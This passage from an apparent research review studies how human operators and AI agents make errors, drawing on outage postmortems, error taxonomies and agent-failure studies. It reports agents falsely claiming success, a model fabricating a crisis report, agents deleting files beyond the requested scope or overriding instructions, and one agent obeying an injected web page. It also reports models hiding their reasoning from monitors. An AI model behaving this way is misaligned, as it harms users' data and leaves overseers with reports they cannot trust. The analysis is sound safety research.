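The main latent condition was a tool that allowed an operator to remove too many servers too quickly. Another was lack of practice, since AWS had not fully restarted the affected parts of S3 in its larger regions for many years, and the service had grown enormously since then. The command ran at 9:37 a.m., and S3 was not back to normal until 1:54 p.m. For the first two hours, AWS could not update its public status page because the page's administration console depended on S3. The summary reports no loss of data.

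Unlike GitLab, AWS restricted the command. The tool now removes servers more slowly and blocks any removal that would take part of the service below its minimum capacity. This limit works equally well against typing errors and misunderstandings, so AWS did not need to know which had happened. The companies probably chose differently because AWS removes servers through a dedicated tool that can enforce a limit, whereas an engineer can destroy a database with many different ordinary commands. AWS also started checking its other tools for similar gaps, brought forward work on dividing S3 into smaller units that restart faster, and changed the status console to run in several regions.

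### Atlassian's customer sites, April 2022

Atlassian makes Jira and Confluence, which companies use to track work and share documents. Each customer's products belong to a "site". In April 2022 the company wanted to remove an obsolete app from its customers' sites, and one team asked another to run an existing deletion script. In its review, Atlassian (2022) reports that the first team supplied the identifiers of whole sites instead of those of the app. The script passed them to an interface that accepted both kinds of identifier and deleted whatever they identified. Within 23 minutes the script had deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers.

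The team that ran the script made a planning mistake, because it did what it intended but wrongly believed that the identifiers belonged to the app. The other team's error is harder to classify, because Atlassian calls it a "communication gap", which could mean that someone copied the wrong list (a slip) or misunderstood which list the script needed (a planning mistake).

Five checks could have caught the problem:

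| Check | Why it missed the wrong identifiers |
|---|---|
| Peer review | Reviewers examined which interface the script called and how, but not what the identifiers referred to |
| Test in the staging environment | The identifiers did not exist there |
| First run on 30 live sites | That list dated from before the mix-up and was correct |
| Deletion interface | It gave no warning that it was about to delete a site |
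| Monitoring | The script used a standard deletion process, so nothing looked abnormal |

The first three checks tested the script, but the error was in its input. The successful run on 30 sites may have made the team more confident in the second list. Testing a command on a sample likewise gives an agent little protection if the sample comes from a different source than the full list.

A customer reported the problem eight minutes after the script started, while it was still deleting sites. Atlassian did not connect the report with the script for another hour. Most of the affected customers couldn't use the normal support form, because it required a valid site address and theirs no longer existed.

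In an earlier statement quoted by TechRadar (2022), Atlassian described a second error. The script could either mark data for deletion, which left it recoverable, or delete it permanently, and the team ran it in "the wrong execution mode". The later review does not mention the mode. If the earlier statement is right, using the correct mode would have made the damage much easier to undo, even with the first error.

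Customers lost access for up to 14 days, but they lost at most the last five minutes of data before the deletion. Atlassian had good backups and knew how to restore a single site, but had no automated way to restore hundreds. Its first method took about 70 steps and 48 hours per batch. A second method reused the old identifiers, which cut this to about 30 steps and 12 hours.

Atlassian immediately blocked bulk deletion of sites. It also promised to make all deletions reversible for a period, carry them out in stages, and test beforehand that it could restore the data. By November, Atlassian (2022) had reduced the number of services that could delete data and was preparing a mandatory delay before site deletions. Railway made a similar change after the PocketOS deletion.

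### What companies leave out

Companies choose which postmortems to publish, and these three outages were too visible to leave unexplained. An operator who deletes the wrong folder and restores it ten minutes later is unlikely to appear in a public report. Published postmortems are useful for studying how errors combine with latent conditions, but because of this selection they cannot show how common each kind of error is.

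Companies also choose what to include in their postmortems. InfoQ's *Fatigue, Spam, and Lack of Backups Take down GitLab.com* (2017) names engineer fatigue as one of the causes of the GitLab outage, but GitLab's postmortem does not mention it. Companies also have to reassure customers, so they may favour causes they have already found a way to fix. Researchers need private records or experiments to estimate how often operators make errors.

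### Operator error in the field and in the laboratory

For *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?*, Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson (2003) obtained private records from three large internet services on condition of anonymity. Two services gave access to their databases of technical problems, and the third supplied its postmortems. The initial data covered three to seven months per service and contained 117 failures that users could have noticed. Another five months of records from one service added 21 more.

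The researchers treated operators as a component of the system, like disks and software, and attributed each failure to the first component that failed. Operator error was the largest cause in two of the three services. *Understanding and Dealing with Operator Mistakes in Internet Services* (Nagaraja, Oliveira and colleagues, 2004) gives operator error's share of failures as 19% to 36%, depending on the service. Attributing each failure to the first component that failed affects such figures. Under this rule, the GitLab outage could be attributed to the overload that stopped the copying, with the deletion not counted at all.

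Hardware and software failed more often than operators, but the services had spare machines that took over before users noticed. Spares gave little protection against operator errors, because operators tend to change files that affect the whole service. More than half of the operator errors were wrong settings, and most occurred during routine maintenance rather than emergencies. These errors often took longer to repair than other failures.

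During the study, one service lost its own database of problem reports. The tape backup had not run for a year and a half, but staff thought this unimportant because a second machine held a copy. One night the main disk failed, and later that evening an operator wiped the second machine, unaware that it now held the only copy. Oppenheimer and colleagues conclude that this was operator error, though an understandable one. The wipe was a planning mistake, based on the false premise that the main copy was intact.

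Nagaraja and colleagues watched operators directly. They built a test auction website from eight servers and recruited 21 volunteers: 14 graduate students, five professional programmers and two members of their department's operations staff. In each of the 43 experiments, a volunteer either carried out maintenance, such as adding a server, or tried to repair a fault the researchers had introduced. A special shell recorded every command and its result, producing a record similar to an agent's transcript but without the reasoning.

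The volunteers made 42 mistakes, of which 24 were wrong settings and 14 were incorrect restarts. Nineteen of the mistakes slowed the site down. Only two of the 14 people who added a server did so without a mistake. Experts also made many mistakes, partly because they did the hardest tasks. When the database server had a faulty disk, three of four experts had not found the cause after about two hours. Two of those three had seen log messages about the disk fault but misread this feedback and ignored it.

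Other volunteers paid too much attention to the logs. One message suggested that the web server was busy and that the operator should raise the `MaxClients` setting. Some did so without considering whether this was the real problem. In Rasmussen's terms, they took the message as a sign when they should have taken it as a symbol.

These mistakes are difficult to sort by intention. For example, several volunteers started the wrong one of two installed copies of the web server. A volunteer who meant to start the other copy made a slip, whereas one who did not know there were two copies acted on a false belief. Nagaraja and colleagues avoided this problem by classifying the mistakes by their effect on the service, but their categories do not show which remedy the operator needed. They proposed testing each change in a hidden part of the live system before exposing it to users, and they calculated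 that this would have caught 28 of the 42 mistakes.

### From the operator to the organisation

Aviation investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) to look beyond the operator and sort the causes of accidents into four levels. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed it from Reason's distinction between active and latent failures. Unsafe acts are the operator's errors and violations, such as the wrong input at AWS. Preconditions for unsafe acts are circumstances that make errors more likely, such as fatigue or two servers with nearly identical names. Unsafe supervision includes poor planning or oversight, and arguably covers Atlassian's peer review. Organisational influences are organisation-wide decisions and habits, such as GitLab's failure to make anyone responsible for backups.

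*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on this approach and sorts the causes of AI agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the harness. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to observe, understand, decide or act, and they come last in the chain of causes. The term "cognitive error" describes behaviour and does not assume that agents think as people do.

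Applied to the GitLab outage, the framework gives this result:

| Factor | In the GitLab outage |
|---|---|
| System | No direct equivalent; the engineer's training and experience come closest |
| Contextual: task | An urgent manual repair without a proper written procedure |
| Contextual: tools | `pg_basebackup` waited without saying so, and the command prompt did not make the server obvious |
| Contextual: information | The documentation did not explain the wait |
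| Cognitive: observation | The engineer overlooked which server the session was on |
| Cognitive: understanding | The engineers took normal silence for a fault |
| Cognitive: decision-making | The engineer chose to delete files on an untested guess |
| Cognitive: action execution | The engineer deleted the primary's directory |

The failed backups do not clearly fit any factor in Ezell and colleagues' framework, although they determined how much data GitLab lost. The framework focuses on what made the operator fail, so explaining the damage also requires something like the organisational level of HFACS. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that their list of factors is incomplete.

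The framework's cognitive categories are also broader than those of human error research. Decision-making includes misunderstanding the user, forgetting the goal and prioritizing the wrong instruction, so a planning mistake, a lapse and a violation could all fall under it. The framework is better at showing who could make a change. Developers can alter system factors, and the companies that use agents can alter much of the context.

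### Twenty-two postmortems from one agent system

The emails about GitLab's failed backups never reached anyone who could act on them. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, found the same problem in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner. Wu, who built and operates the system, wrote 22 postmortems over eight weeks with Claude's help and counted at least 28 occasions in them when an error signal existed but did not reach a human in a usable form.

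Wu sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice:

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the environment | 1 | A monitoring script worked on the development machine but stopped on the live one |
| Wrong assumption in the design | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, none of them the right one, and continued without it |
| Error swallowed or diluted | 5 | A used-up quota reached the owner only as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
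| Fabrication | 4 | A model turned error messages into a report about a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face |
| Omitted step or blind diagnostic tool | 8 | A new job never ran because nobody added it to the schedule |

The incidents went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. In the longest, the operating system blocked a backup to an external disk. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, and the investigators misread their empty output as normal.

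People found about 70% of the failures by reading the assistant's output and noticing something odd. The system's 4,286 automated tests caught almost none of the failures. But the study includes only failures that got past automatic checks, so we can infer little from this about how useful the tests were overall. Wu also reviewed 15 incidents to see whether the system's regular audit could have prevented them. The audit could not have fully prevented any, but with the checks Wu later added, it would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of them.

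The study covers a single system, and Wu and Claude both ran that system and classified its incidents, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere. Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* provides broader evidence on one type of failure. Across 9,876 customer-service runs with eight model families, agents often reported success when the requested action had not happened. These false reports accounted for 45% to 48% of failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom tasks.

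### "Human error" as a stopping point

The physician Richard Cook and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker argued that an inquiry that ends with "human error" stops too early. In Dekker's view, people do what makes sense to them given their knowledge, goals and attention at the time, so investigators have to find out why an action that looks foolish afterwards seemed reasonable before. Cook's essay *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) adds that serious accidents happen only when several failures occur together, and that knowing the outcome makes the warning signs seem clearer than they were.

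The three outages largely support this objection. If the inquiry had stopped at the GitLab engineer's slip, the backups would have stayed broken. Atlassian goes further, saying "people don't cause incidents", because systems allow mistakes to happen.

Tracing causes further back does not always produce a better explanation, though. GitLab asked "why?" five times about its outage and ended with a troll who had reported an employee for abuse, but did not ask why the engineer mistook `db1` for `db2`. The planned change to the command prompts addresses that slip, while better documentation addresses the earlier false premise. Error categories help investigators choose between such remedies, and using them does not require treating the operator as the whole cause.

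Some of the objection to blaming the operator no longer applies when the operator is a model. People who expect punishment hide their errors, so blame makes an organisation less safe, but a model has no job to lose. Blaming the agent can still end an inquiry too early. "The agent guessed" is a true account of the PocketOS deletion, but it leaves out that the token allowed the agent to delete anything and that the command could not be undone.

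Cook's warning about hindsight applies unchanged to models. Hindsight bias is a greater risk when identifying decisive errors, as Zhao and colleagues did, than when looking for the first mistake, as Rahman and colleagues did. Rahman and colleagues' definition is also closer to what Dekker recommends.

The most important difference between a human operator and an AI agent is that developers can change the agent. If GitLab had dismissed its engineer, the next one would have faced the same confusing prompt. A developer who corrects a tendency in a model corrects it in every copy, so asking what is wrong with the model is more useful than asking what is wrong with one engineer. A company that only uses the model cannot retrain it, so it has to change the tools and permissions instead.

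Wu applies almost all of the objection to models. He argues that in all four fabrication incidents the model behaved as its developers had trained it to, and that the fault lay in the error messages and unlabelled text the system gave it. This is persuasive for the false report about Hugging Face, where redirecting the error messages away from the data would have prevented the whole chain of events. But in another of the incidents, an ordinary script produced the misleading text after the call to the model had failed, so the model's behaviour doesn't explain that incident. The claim that a model behaved as trained is also true of everything it does, including errors that a better model would avoid.

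After a human error, investigators can only imagine whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same, but after an agent's error they can recreate the situation and run it many times, with the same model and with others. If most models make the same error, the tools or instructions are probably at fault, and if only one does, that model probably is. For this reason, Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include the exact model version and settings. They also recommend that developers keep complete logs in case investigators need them. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, so the evidence may be gone if an investigation starts late.

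## Assigning a failure to a category

Two people who read the same transcript may choose different categories because they judge different steps, or because they disagree about what the agent knew. They can avoid some of these disagreements by answering the same questions in the same order:

| Question | What to examine | What follows from the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which step went wrong first? | The chain of steps leading back from the damage | Judge this step, and record later errors as its consequences |
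| 2. What could the agent have known then? | The text in its context, and any check that was worth its cost | If nothing would have revealed the problem, the agent made no error; look for latent conditions |
| 3. What did it intend? | The reasoning written before the command | If the reasoning is missing or too vague, list every category that remains possible |
| 4. Did the command match the intention? | The command itself, not its effect | If not, execution slip |
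| 5. Did the agent read the latest output correctly? | The output it received and what it wrote next | If not, or if it never checked the result, misread feedback |
| 6. Was the instruction it departed from still in view? | The exact text the model received | Missing: lapse. Registered and overridden: violation. Present but unmentioned: uncertain |

A failure that is still unclassified after all six questions is a planning mistake if the reader can name the false premise, wrong goal, wrong scope or missing knowledge behind it. Otherwise it should stay unclassified. Some agents choose a sensible approach but can't write a working program, and none of the categories describes that well.

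*AgentRx* (2026) also gives annotators a checklist of yes/no questions. One of them, whether the plan would have been feasible and correct without the obstacle, helps answer the second question in the table. If the answer is yes, the environment probably caused the failure. But *AgentRx* has a single category for skipping required steps and adding unnecessary ones, which could cover a lapse, a violation or a plan with the wrong scope.

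### Judging a step without hindsight

Hindsight bias affects the first two questions most, especially when annotators look for the decisive error with the whole run in front of them.

*AgenTracer* (2025) tests more formally for a decisive error. It replaces one action with an ideal one and simulates the rest of the run again. If the run succeeds, the original action was decisive. A decisive result shows that the action caused the failure, but not that the agent should have known better. By this test, deleting the animation in `/srv/tmp-render` was decisive even if the agent had checked the directory thoroughly first.

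Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the opening steps of 600 runs and asked whether each run had already passed lock-in, the point after which the agent never recovered. The model flagged at most 8.7% of the failures before lock-in. A careful person might do better, but warning signs that seem obvious in a finished transcript are evidently hard to see during the run.

An annotator can reduce the bias by hiding everything after the command, deciding what the agent could have known, and only then reading on. Some bias will remain, because the damage drew attention to that command.

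### The missing `sudo`

In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro took `sudo: not found` to mean that it lacked permission to create `/srv/shared`. Zhao and colleagues use this run as their example of a false premise, and it is a good test of the procedure.

The agent first responded reasonably to the message. It tried `mkdir` without `sudo`, which created the folder, but a second command on the same line produced the message again. The agent then wrote, "I lack permissions to create /srv/shared", and moved to a folder under `/tmp`. This is the step to judge because the earlier misunderstanding had not yet done any harm.

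By then the agent could have learned that the folder existed by running `ls -ld /srv/shared`. It intended to work somewhere it had permission to write, and its command did create a folder in `/tmp`, so this was not a slip. Under the fifth question, the failure is misread feedback, because the agent took a message about a missing program to be about permissions.

The agent chose another location only because its misreading led it to think the requested one was impossible. On its own, that choice would also look like a necessary violation under the sixth question, because the agent still had the requested location in view and knowingly departed from it.

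"False premise" also fits, since the agent acted on an unverified assumption. The two definitions overlap because almost every misreading leaves the agent with a false belief.

Moving this one run would hardly affect the totals, but applying the same rule to every run might. Output misreadings and ignored signals made up 8.5% of the decisive errors, or about 100 runs, while false premises made up 30.7%, or about 363 runs. If *f* is the fraction of false premises that came from misreading output, then

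share of misread feedback = 8.5% + *f* × 30.7%

At *f* = 10% the share is 11.6%. It reaches 17%, twice its value at *f* = 0, when *f* is just over a quarter, and about 24% when *f* is one half. The share of planning mistakes falls by the same amount. The finding that misread feedback rarely starts a failure therefore depends partly on how annotators treat false beliefs. Zhao and colleagues do not divide false premises by origin, but they have released the annotated runs, so other researchers could do so.

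Good agreement between annotators would not expose this problem, because annotators who share one set of definitions can consistently label a failure "false premise" while annotators who share another set label the same failure "misread feedback" just as consistently.

### Reading intention from written reasoning

Answering the third question requires assuming that an agent's written reasoning shows what it intended. That assumption depends on four others: the transcript contains the reasoning, the reasoning includes a definite decision, the agent usually does what it has decided, and the reasons it gives are the ones that led to the decision.

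Transcripts do not always contain the agent's reasoning. OpenHands, a harness used in both large studies of failed runs, does not expose it. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), found that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. As models improve, annotators may have to leave the third question unanswered more often.

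Even when the reasoning is visible, the decision can be hard to extract. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker and compared their stated decisions with their moves. When a program searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise", the moves appeared to contradict the decisions in 22% to 26% of cases. When the models had to state the decision on a separate, labelled line, this fell to between 0.7% and 1.8%. The program had often picked up an option that the model mentioned and then rejected. Someone reading a transcript could make the same error and record a slip that never happened.

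The low figures support the premise that agents do what they decide, at least in poker. Slips may be more common in the shell, where commands can be long and each option or file name is another chance to deviate. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, found a mismatch between reasoning and action in 13.2% of the failures they labelled. That figure is a share of failures, not of all decisions, so it doesn't contradict the poker result.

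The weakest premise is that the stated reasons produced the decision. Wang asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write down its estimate of its hand, the rule it was using and its decision. In one case the model put its chance of winning at 42%, restated a rule that clearly required a raise, and decided only to match the bet because its hand was "marginal". Such departures from its own rule explained a third of the traceable errors, and nearly all were more cautious than the rule, so something else was evidently influencing its choices. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically cut the departures from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

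A transcript is better evidence of what an agent meant to do than of why. Annotators should therefore be less confident when separating a violation from misjudged authority, which requires knowing the agent's reasons, than when separating a slip from a planning mistake, which mostly requires knowing what it meant to do. A mismatch between reasoning and command can also mean that the agent concealed its plan, but a slip is the simpler explanation when the difference serves no apparent purpose.

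### Cohen's kappa

Researchers check a set of categories by having two people label the same cases independently. The percentage of matching labels can be misleading, because people who mostly use one common label will often match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed proportion of matching labels and *p*ₑ is the proportion expected by chance. Suppose two people label 100 failed runs:

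| | B: misread feedback | B: something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: misread feedback | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A: something else | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two people agree on 90 of the 100 runs, so *p*ₒ is 0.90. If each had assigned the same number of each label at random, both would have chosen misread feedback in 1% of runs (0.1 × 0.1) and something else in 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so *p*ₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. Each person confirms only half of the other's cases of misread feedback, which readers can't tell from the 90% agreement alone. Similarly, people can have a high kappa across many categories and still disagree on the rare ones.

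### How well annotators agree

The studies of agent failures report a wide range of kappas. The table includes MAST, Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy of 14 failure modes, and *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which had Claude Sonnet 4 label failures more than once.

| Study | Who labelled | What they decided | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Two people, starting from a model's draft | Main labels for each failed run | 0.78–0.94 (0.83 for causes) |
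| Rahman and colleagues | Two people | Whether the run went wrong | 0.77 |
| | Two people | Which step was the first mistake | 0.73 |
| | Two Gemini models | Which of 10 families a mistake belonged to | 0.66 |
| | Two Gemini models | Which of 88 fine categories | 0.30 |
| Cemri and colleagues | People, after rounds of discussion | Which MAST failure modes occurred | 0.88 |
| | People, on systems new to the study | The same | 0.79 |
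| | A model compared with people | The same | 0.77 |
| *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* | One model compared with itself | Failure mode | 0.928 |

These numbers are not comparable enough to rank the studies by. The 0.88 for MAST comes from 15 transcripts and from annotators who had discussed their disagreements, so the 0.79 on new systems is a better guide to the agreement other annotators would reach. The 0.94 in the first row is a weighted kappa for the timing of events, which gives partial credit for choosing a nearby step. A model's agreement with itself does not show that its labels are correct, because it may repeat the same error.

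The codebook's overlapping categories make the drop from 0.66 to 0.30 easy to understand. The misreading of `sudo: not found` could be a "false assumption" or a "misdiagnosed cause" in the reasoning family, a "wrong env assumption" in the tool family, or a "misread observation" or "misattributed cause" in the perception family. Some categories also describe what happened rather than why. An agent that deletes the wrong folder has carried out a "destructive action", but it may also have chosen the "wrong target" because of a "false assumption". Rahman and colleagues therefore avoid drawing conclusions from single fine categories.

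*MAESTRO* (2026) found a similar problem when it gave three model judges the final answer from each run and the correct answer. The judges disagreed about the detailed cause of failure even though they had the same information and definitions.

### What accident investigators' experience adds

HFACS, the scheme that aviation investigators use to trace accidents from the operator to the organisation, has been tested more than any scheme for agents. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, 2013), 125 trained coders sorted 95 causes from real accident reports into 19 categories. Overall agreement was acceptable, but it fell below the required minimum in five categories. Two of these were "skill-based error" (roughly, slips and lapses) and "decision error" (roughly, planning mistakes).

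*Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016), the journal version of the study, concludes that HFACS is reliable. It also reports that coders agreed slightly better with their own labels from two weeks earlier than with other people's. *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell) reviewed 14 papers and found acceptable agreement in most of them. Wiegmann and Shappell developed HFACS and worked on both papers, which is a reason to look at other studies too. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* tested the scheme in a small military air traffic control organisation and found low agreement on categories among both controllers and human factors specialists.

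Reviewers can apply human error categories more consistently than this. In *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization*, reviewers examined 430 surgical deaths. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.85 for errors of decision-making, 0.79 for errors of situational awareness (knowing what is going on), and 0.69 across all four of the tool's domains.

Annotators of agent runs have an advantage over the HFACS coders because they can often read what the agent wrote before it acted, which should help with slips and planning mistakes in particular. But they have to find the relevant step in a long transcript before classifying it, whereas the HFACS coders received causes that someone had already extracted.

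### Model judges

Finding the first mistake in a run is hard for models. Rahman and colleagues asked six of them to locate it in runs that people had labelled. The best scores were 26.8% on software engineering runs (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 32.3% on terminal runs (GPT-5.5). Counting answers within three steps of the mistake as correct raised GPT-5.5's terminal score to 53.5%. It did better on biology runs, at 63.2%, but those averaged only about ten steps and included 38 failures.

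Models were better at telling whether a run had gone wrong at all, but they made different errors. About two in five of the software runs that GPT-5.5 flagged as faulty were correct, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of the faulty software runs.

The Claude model that drafted the labels for Zhao and colleagues located the first mistake in only 24.6% of terminal runs when Rahman and colleagues tested it. Its drafts probably needed a lot of correction, although the first mistake is not always the decisive error and the two studies gave the model different instructions. If the annotators accepted some of its wrong choices, their kappa would be higher but their labels less accurate. Labelling a few hundred runs without drafts would show how large this effect is.

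Newer models may do better. In May 2025 the best model scored only 11% on *TRAIL* (2025), a harder test in which models had to locate and classify 841 errors in 148 transcripts. Rahman and colleagues also trained a small model on human labels, and it located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger judges, which suggests that models can learn to find them.

### Root and cascade errors

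A cascade error is one that follows from an earlier error, and any other error is a root error. Suppose the agent in the clean-up task wrongly believes that the logs are in `/var/builds`, and its next eight commands fail with "No such file or directory". Teaching the agent to write better commands would not have prevented any of these failures, because they all follow from the false belief. A simple count of eight invalid commands and one false premise would therefore give the wrong impression that the agent is bad at writing commands.

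Rahman and colleagues found this pattern in 6,967 mistakes, which a model sorted into roots and cascades. The table shows the seven families most relevant here. The last column is an estimate calculated from the other two.

| Family | Mistakes | Share that were root errors | Root errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 3,144 | 35% | about 1,100 |
| Planning and strategy | 1,674 | 46% | about 770 |
| Reasoning | 749 | 69% | about 520 |
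| Tool and environment | 479 | 75% | about 360 |
| Metacognition (such as misjudging its own progress) | 297 | 19% | about 60 |
| Perception | 102 | 51% | about 50 |
| Memory | 86 | 74% | about 60 |

Most action errors were symptoms of earlier errors, but there were so many that action still supplied more root errors than any other family. First mistakes are a clearer guide to where failures begin, and 46% of them were in reasoning or planning and 24% in action. The share of errors that were root errors fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last, as agents increasingly worked with the results of earlier errors. The two Gemini judges agreed on whether errors were root or cascade with a kappa of 0.64, so small differences between families mean little.

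The action family is also much broader than execution slips. Only one of its 14 categories, "action ≠ intent", has the same definition as a slip. An agent that uses the wrong option may not know what the option does, which is a lack of knowledge and not a slip, and an agent that repeats a failed command may have ignored the command's output.

Labeling only one error per run is one way to avoid counting symptoms. *Aegis* (2025) did this for 142 failed runs by classifying the first unsuccessful part of each task and ignoring errors that the agent corrected without affecting the result. This method counts causes more accurately, but it leaves out the agent's later actions, even though one of them may have destroyed data.

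Errors that distinguish failed runs from successful ones can also be symptoms. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that investigate technical problems and found that incorrect verification best separated failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. However, the MAST label applies when an agent approves a wrong result, and failed runs contain more wrong results.

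### MAST, TRACE and the categories used here

Cemri and colleagues developed MAST for multi-agent systems and grouped its 14 failure modes into specification issues, misalignment between agents, and task verification. In *TRACE*, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues analysed about 10,000 runs by seven models and divided failures into action–plan, monitoring and outcome-evaluation failures. They also linked each type to skills such as tracking task state or following a policy. The matches in the table are approximate, and those for *TRACE* are inferences from the names of its classes and skills.

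| Category used here | Nearest modes in MAST | Nearest class in TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Planning mistake | Task derailment; failure to ask for clarification | Action–plan |
| Execution slip | Reasoning–action mismatch | Action–plan |
| Lapse | Loss of conversation history | Monitoring |
| Misread feedback | Incorrect verification; no or incomplete verification | Monitoring or outcome evaluation |
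| Violation | Disobeying the task or role specification | No separate class; closest to the skill of policy adherence |
| None | Step repetition; premature termination; withholding information from another agent | Unclear |

MAST has a mode for slips and classes it as misalignment between agents, although an agent working alone can also make them. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) uses almost the same definition, an action that contradicts the agent's reasoning, but classes it as an action failure. TRACE appears to group slips with planning mistakes.

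The schemes also differ in how they classify misread feedback. TRACE seems to separate what an agent notices during a task from how it judges the final result, which could be useful in long runs. *BenchTrace* (2026) has no separate class for misread feedback. Its three classes are system failures (which come from the environment or interface), strategy failures (flawed planning or decisions) and operation failures (incorrect low-level actions).

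Violations are the hardest category to translate. MAST gives the same label to an agent that disobeyed a specification because it misunderstood the instruction and to one that understood the instruction and overrode it. To compare the number of violations across these studies, someone would have to relabel the transcripts.

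## Which errors predict destructive side effects

A kind of error predicts destructive side effects if errors of that kind destroy something more often than errors in general do. This is a comparison of two probabilities, and their ratio is called the lift. For a kind of error *k*,

lift(*k*) = P(destructive | *k*) / P(destructive | any error)

A lift of 1 means that errors of this kind are exactly as dangerous as the average error. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone reads a large set of transcripts and finds 600 planning mistakes and 100 execution slips:

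| Kind of error | Errors | Destructive errors | Share of all destructive errors | Chance that one error is destructive | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning mistake | 600 | 12 | 60% | 2% | 0.7 |
| Execution slip | 100 | 8 | 40% | 8% | 2.8 |
| Both | 700 | 20 | 100% | 2.9% | 1 |

Planning mistakes account for 60% of destructive errors because they are so common, but a slip is four times as likely to be destructive. A developer who could halve only one kind of error should choose planning mistakes, which would prevent six destructive errors instead of four. A reviewer with time to examine only 50 errors should look at slips, because about four of them would be destructive, compared with about one in 50 planning mistakes.

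A catalogue of harmful incidents contains only the 12 destructive planning mistakes and the 8 destructive slips. If these had come from 60 planning mistakes and 800 slips, 20% of planning mistakes and 1% of slips would be destructive. The catalogue would be identical, but the ranking would be reversed. By Bayes' theorem, the lift for a kind of error equals its share of destructive errors divided by its share of all errors (for slips in the original example, 40% / 14.3% = 2.8). A catalogue gives only the first share, so calculating the lift also requires records that include harmless errors.

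No published study seems to have measured harm in this way for planning mistakes, slips, lapses, misread feedback and violations, but several have measured part of it.

### The errors behind reported harm

Zhong and colleagues took their 290 reports of filesystem misuse from GitHub issues (205), social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and a US government database of software vulnerabilities (11). A third of the reports concerned Claude Code, which may reflect how many people use it more than how dangerous it is. They sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks, and 83 weaknesses not shown to have caused harm. They assessed the impact of the first two groups and the causes of all three. They defined the labels by analysing 100 reports by hand. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions.

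They judged the model to be a cause in 168 reports. The other reports involved only the harness or the user. They did not produce the last column of the table.

| Cause in the model | Reports | Example | Nearest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | 76 | Deleted files that the user wanted to archive | Planning mistake |
| Wrong scope | 50 | Deleted all of a project's code instead of only the files it had created | Planning mistake |
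| Ignored instruction | 38 | Concentrated on the problem and skipped checking the rules | Violation, or uncertain if the reasoning never mentions the instruction |
| Evicted instruction | 28 | Lost an instruction when the harness shortened a long session | Lapse |
| Incorrect tool use | 27 | Wiped a drive because of malformed quoting | Planning mistake or execution slip |
| Prompt injection | 21 | Obeyed an attacker's text on a web page | None |

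A report can have several causes, so the rows overlap. The first two rows and incorrect tool use together cover 130 different reports, so between 103 and 126 reports involved a wrong goal or a wrong scope. Planning mistakes therefore contributed to at least 61% of the reports in which the model was a cause, and slips to at most 16%. These figures correspond to the 60% and 40% in the invented example, and they do not show that a planning mistake is more dangerous than a slip.

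The table has no row for misread feedback, although most of the agents whose reaction is known carried on unaware of the harm. Zhong and colleagues treat this unawareness as a reaction to harm, not a cause of it. Some of these agents probably caused further damage because they had not noticed the first loss, but the totals do not show how many.

The paper also reports causes and impact separately, so a reader cannot tell whether lapses, for example, led to permanent loss more often than wrong goals did. The 207 reports of incidents and attacks have labels for both, so anyone with the labels for each report could work this out. The result would show how severe the reported harm from each kind of error was. It would leave out errors that did no harm and underrepresent minor harm, because people are more likely to report a deleted home directory than a deleted cache.

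The Agent Incident Registry shows how strongly such selection can affect a catalogue. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source and found 602 candidates, which came to 487 records after they merged duplicates. Real harm occurred in 38% of the records, but this share mostly reflects how each event became public. Harm occurred in 87 of the 92 failures without an attacker, and in 2 of the 199 vulnerabilities that researchers or vendors had disclosed responsibly. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 24% involved real harm. Leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raised this to 40%. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates. The share of harm due to each kind of error could be just as sensitive to the choice of sources.

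### Harm in successful runs

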